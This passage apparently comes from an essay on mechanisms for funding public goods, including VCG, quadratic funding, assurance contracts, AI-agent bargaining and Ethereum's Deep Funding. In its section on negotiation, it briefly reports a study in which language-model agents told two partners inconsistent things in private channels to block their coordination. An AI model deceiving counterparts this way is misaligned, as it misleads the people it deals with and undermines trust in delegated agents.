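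It may be easier to ask people which of two options they prefer. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate each person's costs from such comparisons and run VCG on the estimates. They prove that, with high probability, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many. Their method assumes that a person's costs are a weighted sum of known features. With ten features, the guarantee requires more than 55 comparisons from each person. That is feasible for the kind of case they have in mind, such as a household choosing when to run its appliances, but tedious for a ballot.

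Principals could report their values faster through conversation. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025) simulated auctions of six items in which each bidder had an assistant built on a language model. An assistant that began with one open question in plain language reached 75% of the best possible total value after two exchanges with its bidder, while a standard query method needed ten. The bidders were also language models, and the auction was not VCG, so this is only indirect evidence about real principals. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, which studies the allocation of bundles such as university courses, recommends careful study before such a mechanism is deployed, and that seems right.

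### When the best choice is too hard to find

Even if every report is accurate, the allocator may be unable to find the best combination of projects. According to *A Truthful Randomized Mechanism for Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Optimization* (2011), choosing the best k out of m projects is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Allocators usually settle for a good approximation instead, but the proof that principals do best by reporting honestly relied on the allocator choosing the best option.

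Suppose a town can open two of three parks at no cost, and only Ana would use them. Park X alone is worth 6 dollars to her, and Y and Z are worth 5 each. X offers much the same as the other two, so X with either of them is worth only 8, while Y and Z together are worth 10. An allocator that picks the best single park first and then the best addition opens X and one other. If Ana claims that X is worthless, it opens Y and Z, and she gets parks worth 10 dollars to her instead of 8. She pays no tax in either case, because nobody else is affected. So she has to understand the allocator's search method to know what to report, and the mechanism no longer spares her that mental strain.

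*Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (2011) shows that this is a general problem in auctions of many items. Essentially the only shortcut that keeps VCG truthful is to limit the options in advance and then find the exact best one among them. For example, an allocator can consider only 50, 100 and 150 dollars of funding and stay truthful if it always picks the best of the three. For public projects, *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2010) describes an earlier proof about rules that must choose exactly k of m projects. Fast truthful rules can't guarantee much more than 1/√m of the best total, which is about a tenth with a hundred projects. *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) finds that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even a fast randomized rule that makes honesty best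 on average can't guarantee any constant fraction of the best total for this problem.

These are worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. A computer can check all the combinations of twenty projects. If the projects don't affect each other's value and the group has no fixed budget, the allocator can decide on each one separately. The hardness results matter most for an allocator that handles hundreds of overlapping projects at once.

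### Wealth, and trust in the operator and the assistant

The proof relies on the quasi-linear preferences of the running example. Clarke likewise assumed that people's demand for the public good doesn't change with their income. In Tideman and Tullock's example of what goes wrong otherwise, a voter might pay 22 dollars to have option B instead of C and 32 dollars to have A instead of B, but only 50 dollars, not 54, to have A instead of C, because paying the 22 dollars leaves her with less to spend. VCG requires figures that add up, so she has to report an approximation.

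They consider this a minor problem because the taxes are tiny in a large group. By their estimate, if all Americans had voted on the federal budget this way in the 1970s, the taxes would have totalled about $2,000. The taxes can matter more in a small group. Chloe's tax, for example, takes 40% of the net benefit she would otherwise get from the project.

Principals must also trust that the operator applies the published rule. Vickrey worried that a seller might slip in a fake bid just below the highest one, so he wanted a trustworthy third party to hold the bids. Ana faces a similar risk because her tax depends on what Ben and Chloe said about 56.25 dollars of funding, a level that wasn't chosen. An operator who kept the tax money could exaggerate those figures and overcharge her without her noticing. Publishing all the reports would let her assistant check the bill, but everyone would lose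 privacy, and it wouldn't expose reports from people who don't exist.

The assistant has to be trustworthy too. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that a principal does best by telling their assistant the truth exactly when the assistant's response is the best for them of all the actions that any description could have led it to take. Even a well-meant precaution can break this condition. The assistants that Huang and colleagues built multiply the values they infer by 0.75 to avoid bidding too much. If Ana's assistant did that to everything she told it, her honest 5 would reach the allocator as 3.75, and she would do best to claim 6.67. Models can also bid inexactly without such a rule. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a VCG-style auction in which one model bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while another bid close to its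 value but matched it only once.

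## Quadratic funding: a matching pool rewards broad support

Lindahl pricing and VCG require the allocator to have a list of projects, find out what people want from each, and bill everyone. Quadratic funding requires less. People give as much as they like to any project, and a sponsor adds money from a matching pool, using a formula that favours projects with many donors. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl proposed the rule in *Liberal Radicalism* (2018) and published the final version in a journal the next year.

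### The formula

To work out a project's funding, the allocator takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots and squares the total:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ is the first donor's contribution, c₂ the second donor's, and so on. If ten donors give 1 dollar each, the square roots add up to 10, and squaring that sum gives the project 100 dollars, including 90 from the pool. If a single donor gives 10 dollars, squaring the square root gives 10 dollars again, so the pool adds nothing.

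When all gifts are equal, a project's funding grows with the square of the number of donors. If every donor doubles her gift, funding only doubles. A group therefore gains nothing by presenting one project as two, as long as the same people support both. A group that splits into two halves, each with its own project, loses funding because each half gets only a quarter of what the whole group would have received. This gives people a reason to look for a project they can share.

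Freitas (2023), in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, explains the match with a picture from Buterin. Each gift is a square whose area is the amount given, and the squares sit corner to corner along the diagonal of a larger square. The larger square's area is the project's total funding, and the empty space inside it is the match. Gifts of 25, 9 and 4 dollars have sides of 5, 3 and 2, so the larger square measures 10 by 10 and the match is 62 dollars. The empty space consists of two rectangles for every pair of donors, which together add 30 dollars for the first and second donors, 20 for the first and third, and 12 for the second and third. The match therefore depends on pairs of people supporting the same project, and a project with only one donor gets no match.

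### Why selfish donors reach the efficient level

Suppose a donor cares only about her own benefit and takes the other gifts as given. Let S be the sum of the square roots of all the gifts, so that F = S².

1. If she has given c dollars so far, one more dollar from her raises the project's funding by S/√c dollars. This is the derivative of S² with respect to c.
2. Her gain from that dollar is her marginal benefit from funding multiplied by S/√c.
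3. She keeps giving while the gain is more than one dollar. She stops when it equals one dollar, which happens when her marginal benefit is √c/S.
4. √c/S is her square root's share of the total. All the donors stop at the same kind of point, and their shares add up to one, so their marginal benefits add up to one dollar as well.

A dollar of funding costs one dollar, so this is the Samuelson condition and the funding is efficient. Once somebody else has given, the match on a very small gift is so large relative to the gift that anyone who benefits at all does better by giving something than by free riding.

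Ana's benefit is 10√F, which is ten times the sum of the square roots of the gifts. If the root of her gift is x, she gains 10x dollars from it and pays x² dollars. The difference is greatest at x = 5, so she gives 25 dollars. By the same reasoning, Ben gives 9 and Chloe 4. The roots add up to 10, so the project gets the efficient 100 dollars, with 38 from the three of them and 62 from the matching pool.

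| Principal | Gift | Funding added by one more dollar | Benefit from each dollar of funding | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 25 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 75 |
| Ben | 9 | 3.33 | 0.30 | 51 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 36 |

The net benefits add up to 162 dollars, or 100 after subtracting the sponsor's 62. Ana gives 25 dollars, as she did without an allocator, but now Ben and Chloe give too. If Ben went back to free riding, he would save 9 dollars, but funding would fall from 100 to 49 dollars and his benefit from 60 to 42.

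The figures in the fourth column are the Lindahl prices. Under Lindahl pricing, Ana pays 50 cents toward each of the 100 dollars, or 50 dollars in total. Under quadratic funding, she faces that price only on the last dollar she gives. Her earlier dollars were matched more generously, so she pays 25 dollars in total. Ben pays 9 instead of 30, and Chloe 4 instead of 20. These discounts remove the temptation for contributors to understate how much they value the project, but they also mean that 62 dollars must come from outside.

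Buterin and colleagues explain the square roots by treating donors as buyers of influence over a project's funding. A donor who cares twice as much at the margin should get twice the influence, and she will if the price of another unit rises in proportion to the influence she already has. Her total cost then grows with the square of her influence, so the influence of a gift must be its square root. Squaring the sum of these influences converts it back into dollars. Other exponents would provide far too much or too little funding. If the allocator used cube roots and cubes, Ana, Ben and Chloe would push funding to about 839 dollars, for a project that would then be worth only 579 dollars to them. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, the project would get 38 dollars.

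### The case for the rule

Unlike the older rules, quadratic funding lets anyone propose a project at any time, so the sponsor doesn't have to guess what a community needs, which its members often know better. Some screening may remain, since a foundation won't want to match gifts to just anything, but nobody has to list every option in advance. *Quadratic Payments* (Eevee, 2021) also describes quadratic voting, in which people spend voice credits on a fixed list of options and the number of credits needed rises with the square of the number of votes. In quadratic funding, people give real money instead of spending credits.

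An open list especially helps small groups. Suppose that 20 of a town's 1,000 residents want to restore a pond and the rest don't care. A majority vote would give them nothing. If each of the 20 gives 5 dollars, they raise 100 dollars, and full matching brings the total to 2,000. Buterin and colleagues are especially interested in projects whose value only a few people see at first, which majorities tend to reject and private donors tend to underfund.

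The rule also gives weight to people who each gain only a little. Chloe's wishes had no effect on the result under voluntary giving, but here her 4 dollars raise the project's funding from 64 to 100. Many existing matching schemes have a similar aim but use cruder formulas. New York City, for example, matched small campaign contributions at six to one, up to a limit of 175 dollars. Buterin and colleagues object that such ratios and limits are arbitrary, whereas their formula gradually lowers the match rate as a gift grows, and they derive that rate from a theory of efficiency. Under their formula, a project with only one supporter gets no match, just like a private purchase.

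Giving is voluntary, so the allocator never charges anyone for a project she doesn't want. When Chloe's a was only 1, VCG with equal cost shares left her 15 dollars worse off than she would have been with no project. Under quadratic funding she would give 1 dollar and be 17 dollars better off, provided the sponsor doesn't tax her to fill the pool.

These advantages may suit journalism best. News is costly to produce and hard to keep from people who haven't paid, and many readers distrust outlets that depend on the government. With quadratic funding, a government could pay for much of the reporting while readers decided which outlets received the money.

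### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that donors are selfish and give their own money. If they already care about one another's benefit, they give more and the project gets too much funding. If an allocator instead hands out credits that principals can donate but not keep, they have no reason to stop giving at the point the proof requires. Freitas makes a related objection to using the rule for expert panels, whose members direct a foundation's money rather than their own.

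The sponsor has to pay whatever match the formula produces. With ten equal donors, the match is already 90% of the project's funding, so an allocator with a limited pool has to scale the matches down. Each person must have only one account. Otherwise, someone could split a 10-dollar donation equally across ten accounts and get a 90-dollar match instead of none.

Quadratic funding also assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on whether another gets funded, which excludes cases like the bus line and the car park, and that early dollars do more good than later ones. The second assumption fails for a footbridge, which helps nobody when half-built, so people may hold back until they expect others to give. Buterin and colleagues suggest a period in which donors can make and withdraw pledges, so that nobody gets stuck as the only supporter.

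The last premise is that each donor knows how much the others will give, or knows their preferences well enough to work it out. This is plausible for three flatmates but not for the users of a software library.

### When donors don't know one another's values

Freitas and Maldonado drop that premise in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (2022; journal version 2025). In their model, each donor knows her own value for the project but only how likely the others' possible values are. They prove that quadratic funding then reaches the efficient level only under very special conditions, even if only one person's value is unknown to the others.

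The running example happens to meet those conditions. Ana's best gift is 25 dollars whatever Ben and Chloe give, so she doesn't need to know anything about them. In the standard family of benefit functions that Freitas and Maldonado study, this is true only when benefit grows with the square root of funding. Otherwise, a donor's best gift depends on the other gifts, and a donor who guesses those wrong will give the wrong amount.

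Suppose the benefits level off faster, so that the project is worth 50 ln F dollars to Ana, 30 ln F to Ben and 20 ln F to Chloe, where ln is the natural logarithm. If all three know this, they again give 25, 9 and 4 dollars, and the project gets the efficient 100. Now suppose Ben and Chloe think there is a 50% chance that Ana doesn't care about the project at all. If they were sure she didn't, they would give 18 and 8 dollars. Since they aren't sure, they give amounts in between, about 14.20 and 6.30 dollars.

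| | Efficient level | Quadratic funding | Fixed sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana cares | 100 | 118 | 75 |
| Ana doesn't care | 50 | 39 | 75 |

The last column shows the fixed sum a funder would give if they knew only the odds and asked no one. Quadratic funding comes closer to the efficient level than the fixed sum does in both cases. Its average loss is about 1.40 dollars of net benefit, compared with 4.25 for the fixed sum.

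Freitas and Maldonado extend the same comparison to larger groups by simulating up to 200 donors, each equally likely to have a low value or one twice as high. Quadratic funding's advantage over the fixed sum shrank as the number of donors grew. With logarithmic benefits, it shrank towards zero. With benefits that level off faster still, quadratic funding did worse than the fixed sum, losing almost four times as much at 200 donors. With benefits that level off more slowly than the square root, it kept a clear advantage, losing about a quarter as much as the fixed sum. They found these results surprising because Lalley and Weyl had proved that quadratic voting approaches efficiency in large populations even when voters don't know one another's values.

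The comparison probably overstates how well the fixed sum would do. In the simulation, each donor's value is independent of the others', so the total for 200 people is almost predictable and their donations reveal little. A sponsor usually can't tell whether an unfamiliar proposal will interest five people or five thousand, and donations are most informative in that situation. The losses can also be small relative to the project's total benefit. With logarithmic benefits, the loss in dollars levels off as the group grows, while the total benefit keeps rising.

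### Can assistants solve the information problem?

Even donors who know everything about one another face a difficult calculation when deciding how much to give. In an example from Freitas, 1,000 people give $1 each and the project gets $1 million. If one of them gives $2 instead, funding rises by more than $800. She has to work out what that increase is worth to her while everyone else may also be adjusting their gifts. Freitas expects most people to skip the calculation, donate what feels right and hope for a good match.

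How much harm that does depends on the benefits. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each gave as if they were the only donor, they would give 25, 9 and 4 dollars in the running example, which are the right amounts. With the logarithmic benefits, they would give 50, 30 and 20 dollars, and the project would get about 290 dollars instead of 100. A personal assistant can do the arithmetic much better than its principal, but it still has to predict the other gifts.

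The assistants could avoid having to predict other donors' gifts by telling the allocator what their principals want. Buterin and colleagues mention a version where each donor states how much she would give at every level of the others' contributions, and software then finds gifts consistent with all the statements. Freitas analysed a related version where donors report their whole benefit functions, and found that they generally gain by misreporting, because each donor's report changes other people's gifts as well as her own.

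In the logarithmic example, Ana's assistant could report her value as 31 ln F instead of the true 50 ln F. The allocator would then lower her gift from 25 dollars to about 11.90 and raise Ben's from 9 to 11.10 and Chloe's from 4 to 4.90. Funding would drop to 81 dollars, but Ana would be about 2.60 dollars better off. Reports were supposed to replace guesswork, but they bring back a problem with Lindahl pricing, the incentive to understate how much one values the project.

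Another option is to let donors see the running total and revise their gifts over several rounds. That would reduce the guesswork, and assistants could revise far more often than people would. But in 2023, Freitas knew of no proof that such a process ends at the efficient level. He suspected that donors would still act strategically, for example by giving more to draw larger gifts from others.

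## Voluntary agreements negotiated by AI agents

Quadratic funding needs a sponsor to pay 62 of the project's 100 dollars. Ana, Ben and Chloe could also fund the whole project themselves, without a sponsor or an imposed rule, if they agreed on a split. Under voluntary giving, they net 25, 30 and 20 dollars. If Ana pays 66.67 dollars, Ben 21.67 and Chloe 11.67, the project gets its efficient 100 dollars and each of them is 8.33 dollars better off than under voluntary giving. Three people could easily negotiate this, but in a town of ten thousand the talks might cost more than the project.

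Economists use the term "transaction costs" for the effort of finding the people affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, people could settle conflicts such as pollution through private deals, without regulation. AI agents might lower the costs enough to make such deals practical.

### The case for bargaining

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues for such agreements in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences in detail and negotiates for them all day. If a resident's child has asthma, the resident's agent asks a high price to let diesel trucks onto the street, and a truck's agent either pays or picks another route. A neighbour in labour gets through for free. A ban can't make such distinctions, because no planner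 knows what each household can tolerate.

Krier also expects agents to help people who are too scattered to organise today. Ten thousand residents near a factory could form a coalition almost instantly and name a joint price for accepting more pollution. People would start with small matters like the office thermostat, learn to trust the system, and eventually use it to fund national public goods. The state would still enforce contracts, and democratic politics would still decide who starts with which rights.

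In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is already collapsing transaction costs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to greatly reduce the costs of search, negotiation and enforcement, but they don't claim the results will be efficient. For example, when AI lets people apply for jobs with almost no effort, each applicant gains by sending more applications, and employers receive more than they can handle.

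The truck in Krier's example has to pay because the residents have a right to keep it out. Nobody can keep Chloe from enjoying a public good, so she gets the benefit whether or not her agent makes a deal.

### Why staying out pays

Suppose the principals who join a deal choose the funding level that is best for them as a group, share the gains equally and sign a binding contract.

| Who signs | Funding | Ana's net benefit | Ben's | Chloe's | Total |
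| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 100 | 33.33 | 38.33 | 28.33 | 100 |
| Ana and Ben | 64 | 29.50 | 34.50 | 32 | 96 |
| Ana and Chloe | 49 | 27 | 42 | 22 | 91 |
| Nobody | 25 | 25 | 30 | 20 | 75 |

If Ana and Ben sign, Chloe nets 32 dollars by staying out and only 28.33 by joining. Ben has the same temptation if Ana and Chloe sign. Each wants to be the one left out, and if neither gives way, they are back to voluntary giving. (Ben and Chloe have nothing to gain from a deal without Ana, since they would rather leave the whole project to her.)

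A deal between two of the three still achieves most of the possible benefit, but this doesn't hold in larger groups. With a hundred identical principals, a member of any coalition of three or more does better by leaving, so only two stay in and funding reaches 0.04% of the efficient level.

Talking doesn't remove this temptation. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) analyse a similar problem among firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm keeps all of its savings on wages but bears only part of the resulting fall in consumer spending, so it automates too much even if it foresees the outcome perfectly. They conclude that no voluntary agreement among the firms would be self-enforcing. Communication helps when people only need to settle on the same plan, but here each firm gains by breaking it.

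A binding contract holds signers to their promises, but it doesn't bind someone who never signs. Ana and Ben could announce that they will fund nothing extra unless Chloe joins, and she would sign if she believed them. But once she has refused, Ana and Ben each gain 4.50 dollars by going ahead without her, and her assistant can work that out. The threat succeeds only if they can commit to it in advance, and Chloe's assistant might commit to refusing first.

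There is little evidence yet on how AI agents negotiate voluntary agreements. In *SCARCE* (2026), language-model agents bargained over slots in a shared coding system. Some told two partners inconsistent things in separate private channels, which kept the others from coordinating. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that write their own contracts and describes this use of contracts as largely unexplored.

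### Moral public goods

The temptation to stay out matters even more for moral public goods, which are things many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming. In *Moral public goods*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. The nobles care enough about the peasants to prefer that all nobles give, but no noble cares enough to give alone. Rich and poor may therefore all prefer a tax to donations.

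Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) illustrates how much could be at stake with an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can use her galaxy for something only she values, such as simulations of herself, or for something everyone values a thousandth as much, such as a flourishing civilisation. If they all act alone, they choose the private use and each gets a value of 1. If they all switch to the shared use, each gets a value of 1,000, because she values what happens in all million galaxies at a thousandth each.

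But a person who keeps her own galaxy while the rest switch gets 1,000.999. Keeping it gains her very little compared with what the deal brings her, but it is still a gain, and everyone else is in the same position.

The Forethought researchers ended up sceptical that voluntary contracts would solve the problem of funding shared goods, though they at first expected superintelligent AI to make such contracts work by cutting transaction costs and making commitments credible. Better technology might even create new ways to free ride. Suppose an AI can read people's preferences and offers a deal only to those who would accept it. Someone who expects this can alter her own mind to stop caring about the shared good. Nobody then asks her to pay, and the others produce what she originally wanted. Everyone has the same incentive, so the deal collapses. The AI could commit to including everybody who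 ever cared, if it could verify their past values, but then the two sides would race to commit first.

A principal with an assistant has an easier option than altering her mind. She can just rewrite the assistant's instructions.

Forethought also cites a 2010 proof by Saijo and Yamato that certain kinds of one-shot voluntary mechanisms cannot guarantee that everyone contributes. Forethought's researchers have looked less closely at mechanisms with several rounds, but think one might work. For now they prefer governments that can tax, although taxation makes some people pay for things they don't value.

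### Private values and vetoes

Requiring everyone's consent would stop people from enjoying the project without signing, but it creates another problem when people don't know how much the project is worth to one another. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that requires unanimous agreement, where only the person herself knows what a yes is worth to her. If these values are independent, the chance that the group reaches an efficient yes goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the efficient answer. The result holds however the group bargains, so faster or cleverer negotiators can't avoid it.

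Suppose a footbridge costs 10 dollars per resident. Each resident has a 50% chance of valuing it at 30 dollars and otherwise doesn't care. Those who don't care veto any charge, so the rest must pay about 20 dollars each. But a resident who values the bridge can avoid paying by pretending not to care. She will pay, on average, at most 30 dollars times the amount by which pretending would reduce the chance that the bridge is built. In a large group, one person's answer hardly changes that chance, so the group can't raise the money.

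With ten residents, the bridge is worth its cost 83% of the time, but the best possible procedure builds it only 36% of the time. With 100 residents, the bridge is worth its cost more than 99.9% of the time, but the best procedure builds it only about 0.1% of the time. A town that could tax each resident 10 dollars would build it.

Krier proposes a way to deter people from holding out for an absurd price. Homeowners negotiating with a developer could form a bargaining club, in which each privately enters the least she would accept and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that padding an entry only risks losing the deal, because everyone gets the same price. This is true of most members, but the one whose entry sets the price gains by padding it as long as the developer still accepts. Krier would also charge people a fee on the values they claim and make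 those who veto a project compensate those who lose by the veto. These charges could well work, but mainly because people could no longer veto a project without paying, which makes the charges closer to a tax than to a bargain.

Bargaining can underfund a shared project even when nobody has a veto. *Common agency and public good provision under asymmetric information* (Martimort and Moreira, 2010) models two contributors who each privately know what a good is worth to them. Each offers a producer a payment for every possible amount of the good. The producer can claim to each that the other offered little. To guard against this, each offers less for another unit than it is worth to her, so the producer makes too little. Ordinary free riding doesn't cause this shortfall, because people who don't contribute can't use the good in this model.

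### Assurance contracts

Under an assurance contract, people pledge money and pay only if the pledges reach a target. Crowdfunding sites commonly work this way. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates this with a town that needs a dike. A resident may refuse to help because she fears wasting her effort on a dike that stays too low, or because she hopes that others will build it without her. The contract removes the first reason, and it also removes the second if it takes effect only when everyone pledges. Even then, everyone may still decline to pledge because they don't expect the others to.

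Tabarrok's solution is a refund bonus, a small sum the organiser pays to everyone who pledged if the project misses its funding target. In the example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a resident pledges 80 dollars towards something worth 100 to her. If all the others pledge, she nets 20 dollars by joining and nothing by refusing. If they don't, she collects the bonus by pledging. Pledging is best in either case, so everyone pledges and the organiser never pays the bonus.

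This argument works only when every pledge is necessary, in which case a single mistaken refusal makes the project fail. If the contract needs 900 pledges from 1,000 people, each of them would rather be among the 100 who don't pay. Forethought calculated that the contract succeeds 33% of the time if each dollar of the shared good is worth a cent to each of the 1,000 people and they all pledge a dollar with the same probability. In a population of 100 million, the chance of success ranges from very high to almost zero, depending on how much people care about the good. In one case it is 0.001%, even though each signer would gain 900 dollars for a payment of one dollar. Forethought doubts that bonuses would help much, because a bonus is paid only if the project fails, while a free rider hopes that it succeeds.

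Assistants that can communicate with each other might do better than these figures. They could choose 900 signers by lot and ask nobody else, so that each signer knew the contract would fail without her. But this would again be a unanimous contract, which one faulty assistant could cause to fail.

Private values limit these contracts too. Suppose 100 people value a project at amounts spread evenly between zero and one dollar, so that it is worth about 50 dollars to them in total. Tabarrok's formula implies that an organiser who has to offer everyone the same terms can expect to raise only about 2 dollars after bonuses. With 10,000 people, the project is worth about 5,000 dollars and the organiser can expect to raise about 20. In a comment on *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, its author says such contracts can't raise much money mainly because it is hard to find many people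 who value a project above some minimum. The author adds that advanced AI might help by predicting people's values or by letting agents inspect one another's code.

Laboratory results are much more encouraging. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021), groups of ten people had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. When early pledges earned a 20% bonus if the campaign failed, the success rate was more than half again as high as it was without bonuses, and the extra successes brought in enough to cover the bonuses. A 10% bonus worked less well. An earlier experiment, *Donation based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* (2019), also found substantially more success when people could choose among several projects.

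Tabarrok's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) presents the bonuses as a challenge to Samuelson's view that no decentralised pricing system can find the right level of public goods. The 2021 experiment supports a narrower claim, that bonuses help people fund a good project of a known size, which is the problem Tabarrok set out to solve in 1998. The experiment used small groups, and because every project was worth far more than its cost, it didn't test whether people would also turn down a bad one. *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* reports that a small real-money contract outside the laboratory raised nearly three times its target, but most of the money arrived after Tabarrok publicised the offer on his blog.

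### Christiano's norm

In *Distributed public goods provision* (2020), Christiano instead set incentives aside and asked how much people should give if they are willing to be good citizens. He proposed that you should give a project 100 times what a 1% increase in its funding would be worth to you. If a 1% larger budget for Wikipedia would be worth 10 cents a year to you, you should give Wikipedia 10 dollars a year.

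In the running example, a 1% increase from the efficient funding level is one dollar. That dollar is worth 50 cents to Ana, 30 cents to Ben and 20 cents to Chloe, so they give 50, 30 and 20 dollars, the same as under Lindahl pricing.

The three can get there without telling anyone their values. Each assistant looks at the current total, applies the norm and adjusts its gift. If the total starts at 25 dollars, it rises to 50, then 71, 84 and 92, and approaches 100.

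Christiano proves that if nobody dislikes any of the projects, newcomers can never harm a community that follows the norm, however manipulative they are. If only Ana and Ben follow it, Ana nets $40 and Ben nets $24. If Chloe joins, funding rises, and Ana nets $50 and Ben $30. Even if Chloe exaggerates her interest, Ana's and Ben's benefits rise by at least as much as their payments.

He acknowledges that people can do better by ignoring the norm and that nobody can easily check whether they follow it. If the other two follow it, Chloe nets 32 dollars by giving nothing and 20 by following it, while Ben nets 42 by giving nothing and 30 by following it. Ana nets 50 dollars either way.

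An assistant might still follow the norm because its developer made it the default, and that one decision would cover millions of principals. But competition works against such a default. Krier expects users to move to whichever agents serve them best, and an agent that quietly keeps Chloe's 20 dollars for her serves her better than one that follows the norm.

Assistants built on the same model might also reason that they will all make the same choice. An agent that keeps its money should then expect its counterparts to keep theirs, so it can't hope to free ride on them. Forethought describes this kind of reasoning among distant agents that can't communicate. It's unclear whether real assistants would reason this way, or whether their principals would let them.

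Open code would let assistants check, before paying, that the others apply the norm. But each assistant applies the norm to the value its principal reports, and Chloe can tell hers that the project is worth nothing to her.

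## Letting AI models estimate what projects are worth

If an allocator can't rely on what Chloe tells her assistant, it could estimate what the project is worth to her from other evidence, such as how often she uses similar projects. The estimate can be rough. In the running example, the three values of a add up to 10. An allocator that guesses this total, funds the project accordingly and bills all three principals achieves more net benefit than voluntary giving as long as its guess is between 5 and 15.

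Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum and co-invented quadratic funding, proposed a way to organise such estimates in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. People supply a small number of careful judgements, and AI systems make the many decisions that follow from them. The simplest design would give one model everybody's instructions and control of the money. Buterin thought this might be good enough for many purposes, but not for a lasting institution that people have to accept as neutral. Training leaves a model with preferences about particular people and outcomes, and outsiders can't reliably find these preferences even if they can download the model. The institution would also need a new model every few months. He preferred simple rules under which any AI system can compete. In *AI With Us, Not Without Us* (2026), he again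 criticised the vision of a future run by enormous data centres that are all copies of the same thing.

### How Deep Funding works

Deep Funding applies this idea to the open-source software that Ethereum relies on. The first version, as described by Gitcoin, an organisation that runs funding rounds for such software, had four steps:

1. The organisers map which software depends on which. They started from the main programs that run the Ethereum network and followed their dependencies for two steps, which produced more than 40,000 links.
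2. Contestants build AI models that propose a weight for every link, meaning the share of the credit for one project that belongs to another.
3. Expert jurors judge a random sample. They see two projects and decide which is more valuable, and by what factor.
4. The models that best fit the jurors' answers determine how to divide the money.

The pilot set aside $170,000 for the software projects, $40,000 for the best-fitting models and another $40,000 for interesting open-source entries.

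Jurors' answers rarely fit together. Suppose one juror values project X at four times Y, a second values Y at twice Z, and a third values X at only twice Z, although the first two answers imply eight times. The contest compared the logarithms of these factors with the logarithms of the factors in each entry and squared the errors. The best entry under that method puts X at about 3.2 times Z and gives X 58% of the money, Y 23% and Z 18%.

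Even if jurors answer their question correctly, dividing the money in proportion to their answers can give the wrong split. In the earlier example with a pot of 50 dollars, the best split was 40 dollars for the first project and 10 for the second. At equal funding the first project is worth exactly twice as much as the second, so an honest juror would answer "twice", and a proportional split would give the first project only 33 dollars. That mistake loses less than 2 dollars out of 158 in total benefit. The loss could be far larger with a project that everyone depends on but that already has all the money it can use.

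### From a contest to a market

In a contest, one person can enter several models and collect a prize for whichever happens to do well. Contestants also have to assign a weight to every project, including those they know nothing about. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, in *Deep Funding*, therefore proposed a prediction market. Traders buy tokens that pay out according to the weight the jury eventually gives a project. If a token costs 3 cents and a trader expects the jury to give the project 4%, she buys, which pushes the price up. The prices then serve as the weights.

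Jurors need to check only a sample of the dependencies. Traders don't know which ones the jury will pick, so they have reason to price all of them carefully. Yeung and colleagues compare the traders to students who have to study every topic because any might come up in the exam.

The organisers tried both methods in late 2025, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update on the round that followed. Experts made about 700 comparisons among 45 projects. Contestants entered 30 models, and the winning model's weights determined each project's share of the funds. In the parallel market, traders staked more than $10,000. The organisers put in about $44,000 to keep trading going and got about $38,000 back. They count the $6,000 difference as the price of the information.

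Gitcoin's GG24 round then reserved $350,000 for 98 projects and their dependencies, to be split according to market prices. The winning model from the trial helped choose the projects. It picked 80 of 201 candidates, and the operators kept 53 of those. The operators also carried over 44 projects from the trial without further checks and added the software that runs Deep Funding.

A separate market estimates each project's originality, the share of its money it should keep rather than pass on to its dependencies. If go-ethereum, one of the main programs for running the network, had a weight of 10% and an originality score of 80%, it would keep $28,000 of its $35,000 and its dependencies would share the other $7,000. At the time of the update, its actual weight was 3.1%, and the highest was 3.3%, for a developer tool called Foundry. The operators planned to publish the judgements, settle the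 bets and finalise the payments only after the next round, GG25.

Trading totaled only about $1,500 when the operators wrote the update. They argue that a project that bids up its own token hands other traders a profit, but this deters manipulation only if the project loses more on the bet than it gains in funding. In the go-ethereum example, pushing the originality score up to 100% would bring the project another $7,000. It would lose at most 20 cents per token, so it would have to buy more than 35,000 tokens to lose more than it gained. Gitcoin lets evaluators override the market if they suspect manipulation or prices swing too much.

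### What the jurors' answers looked like

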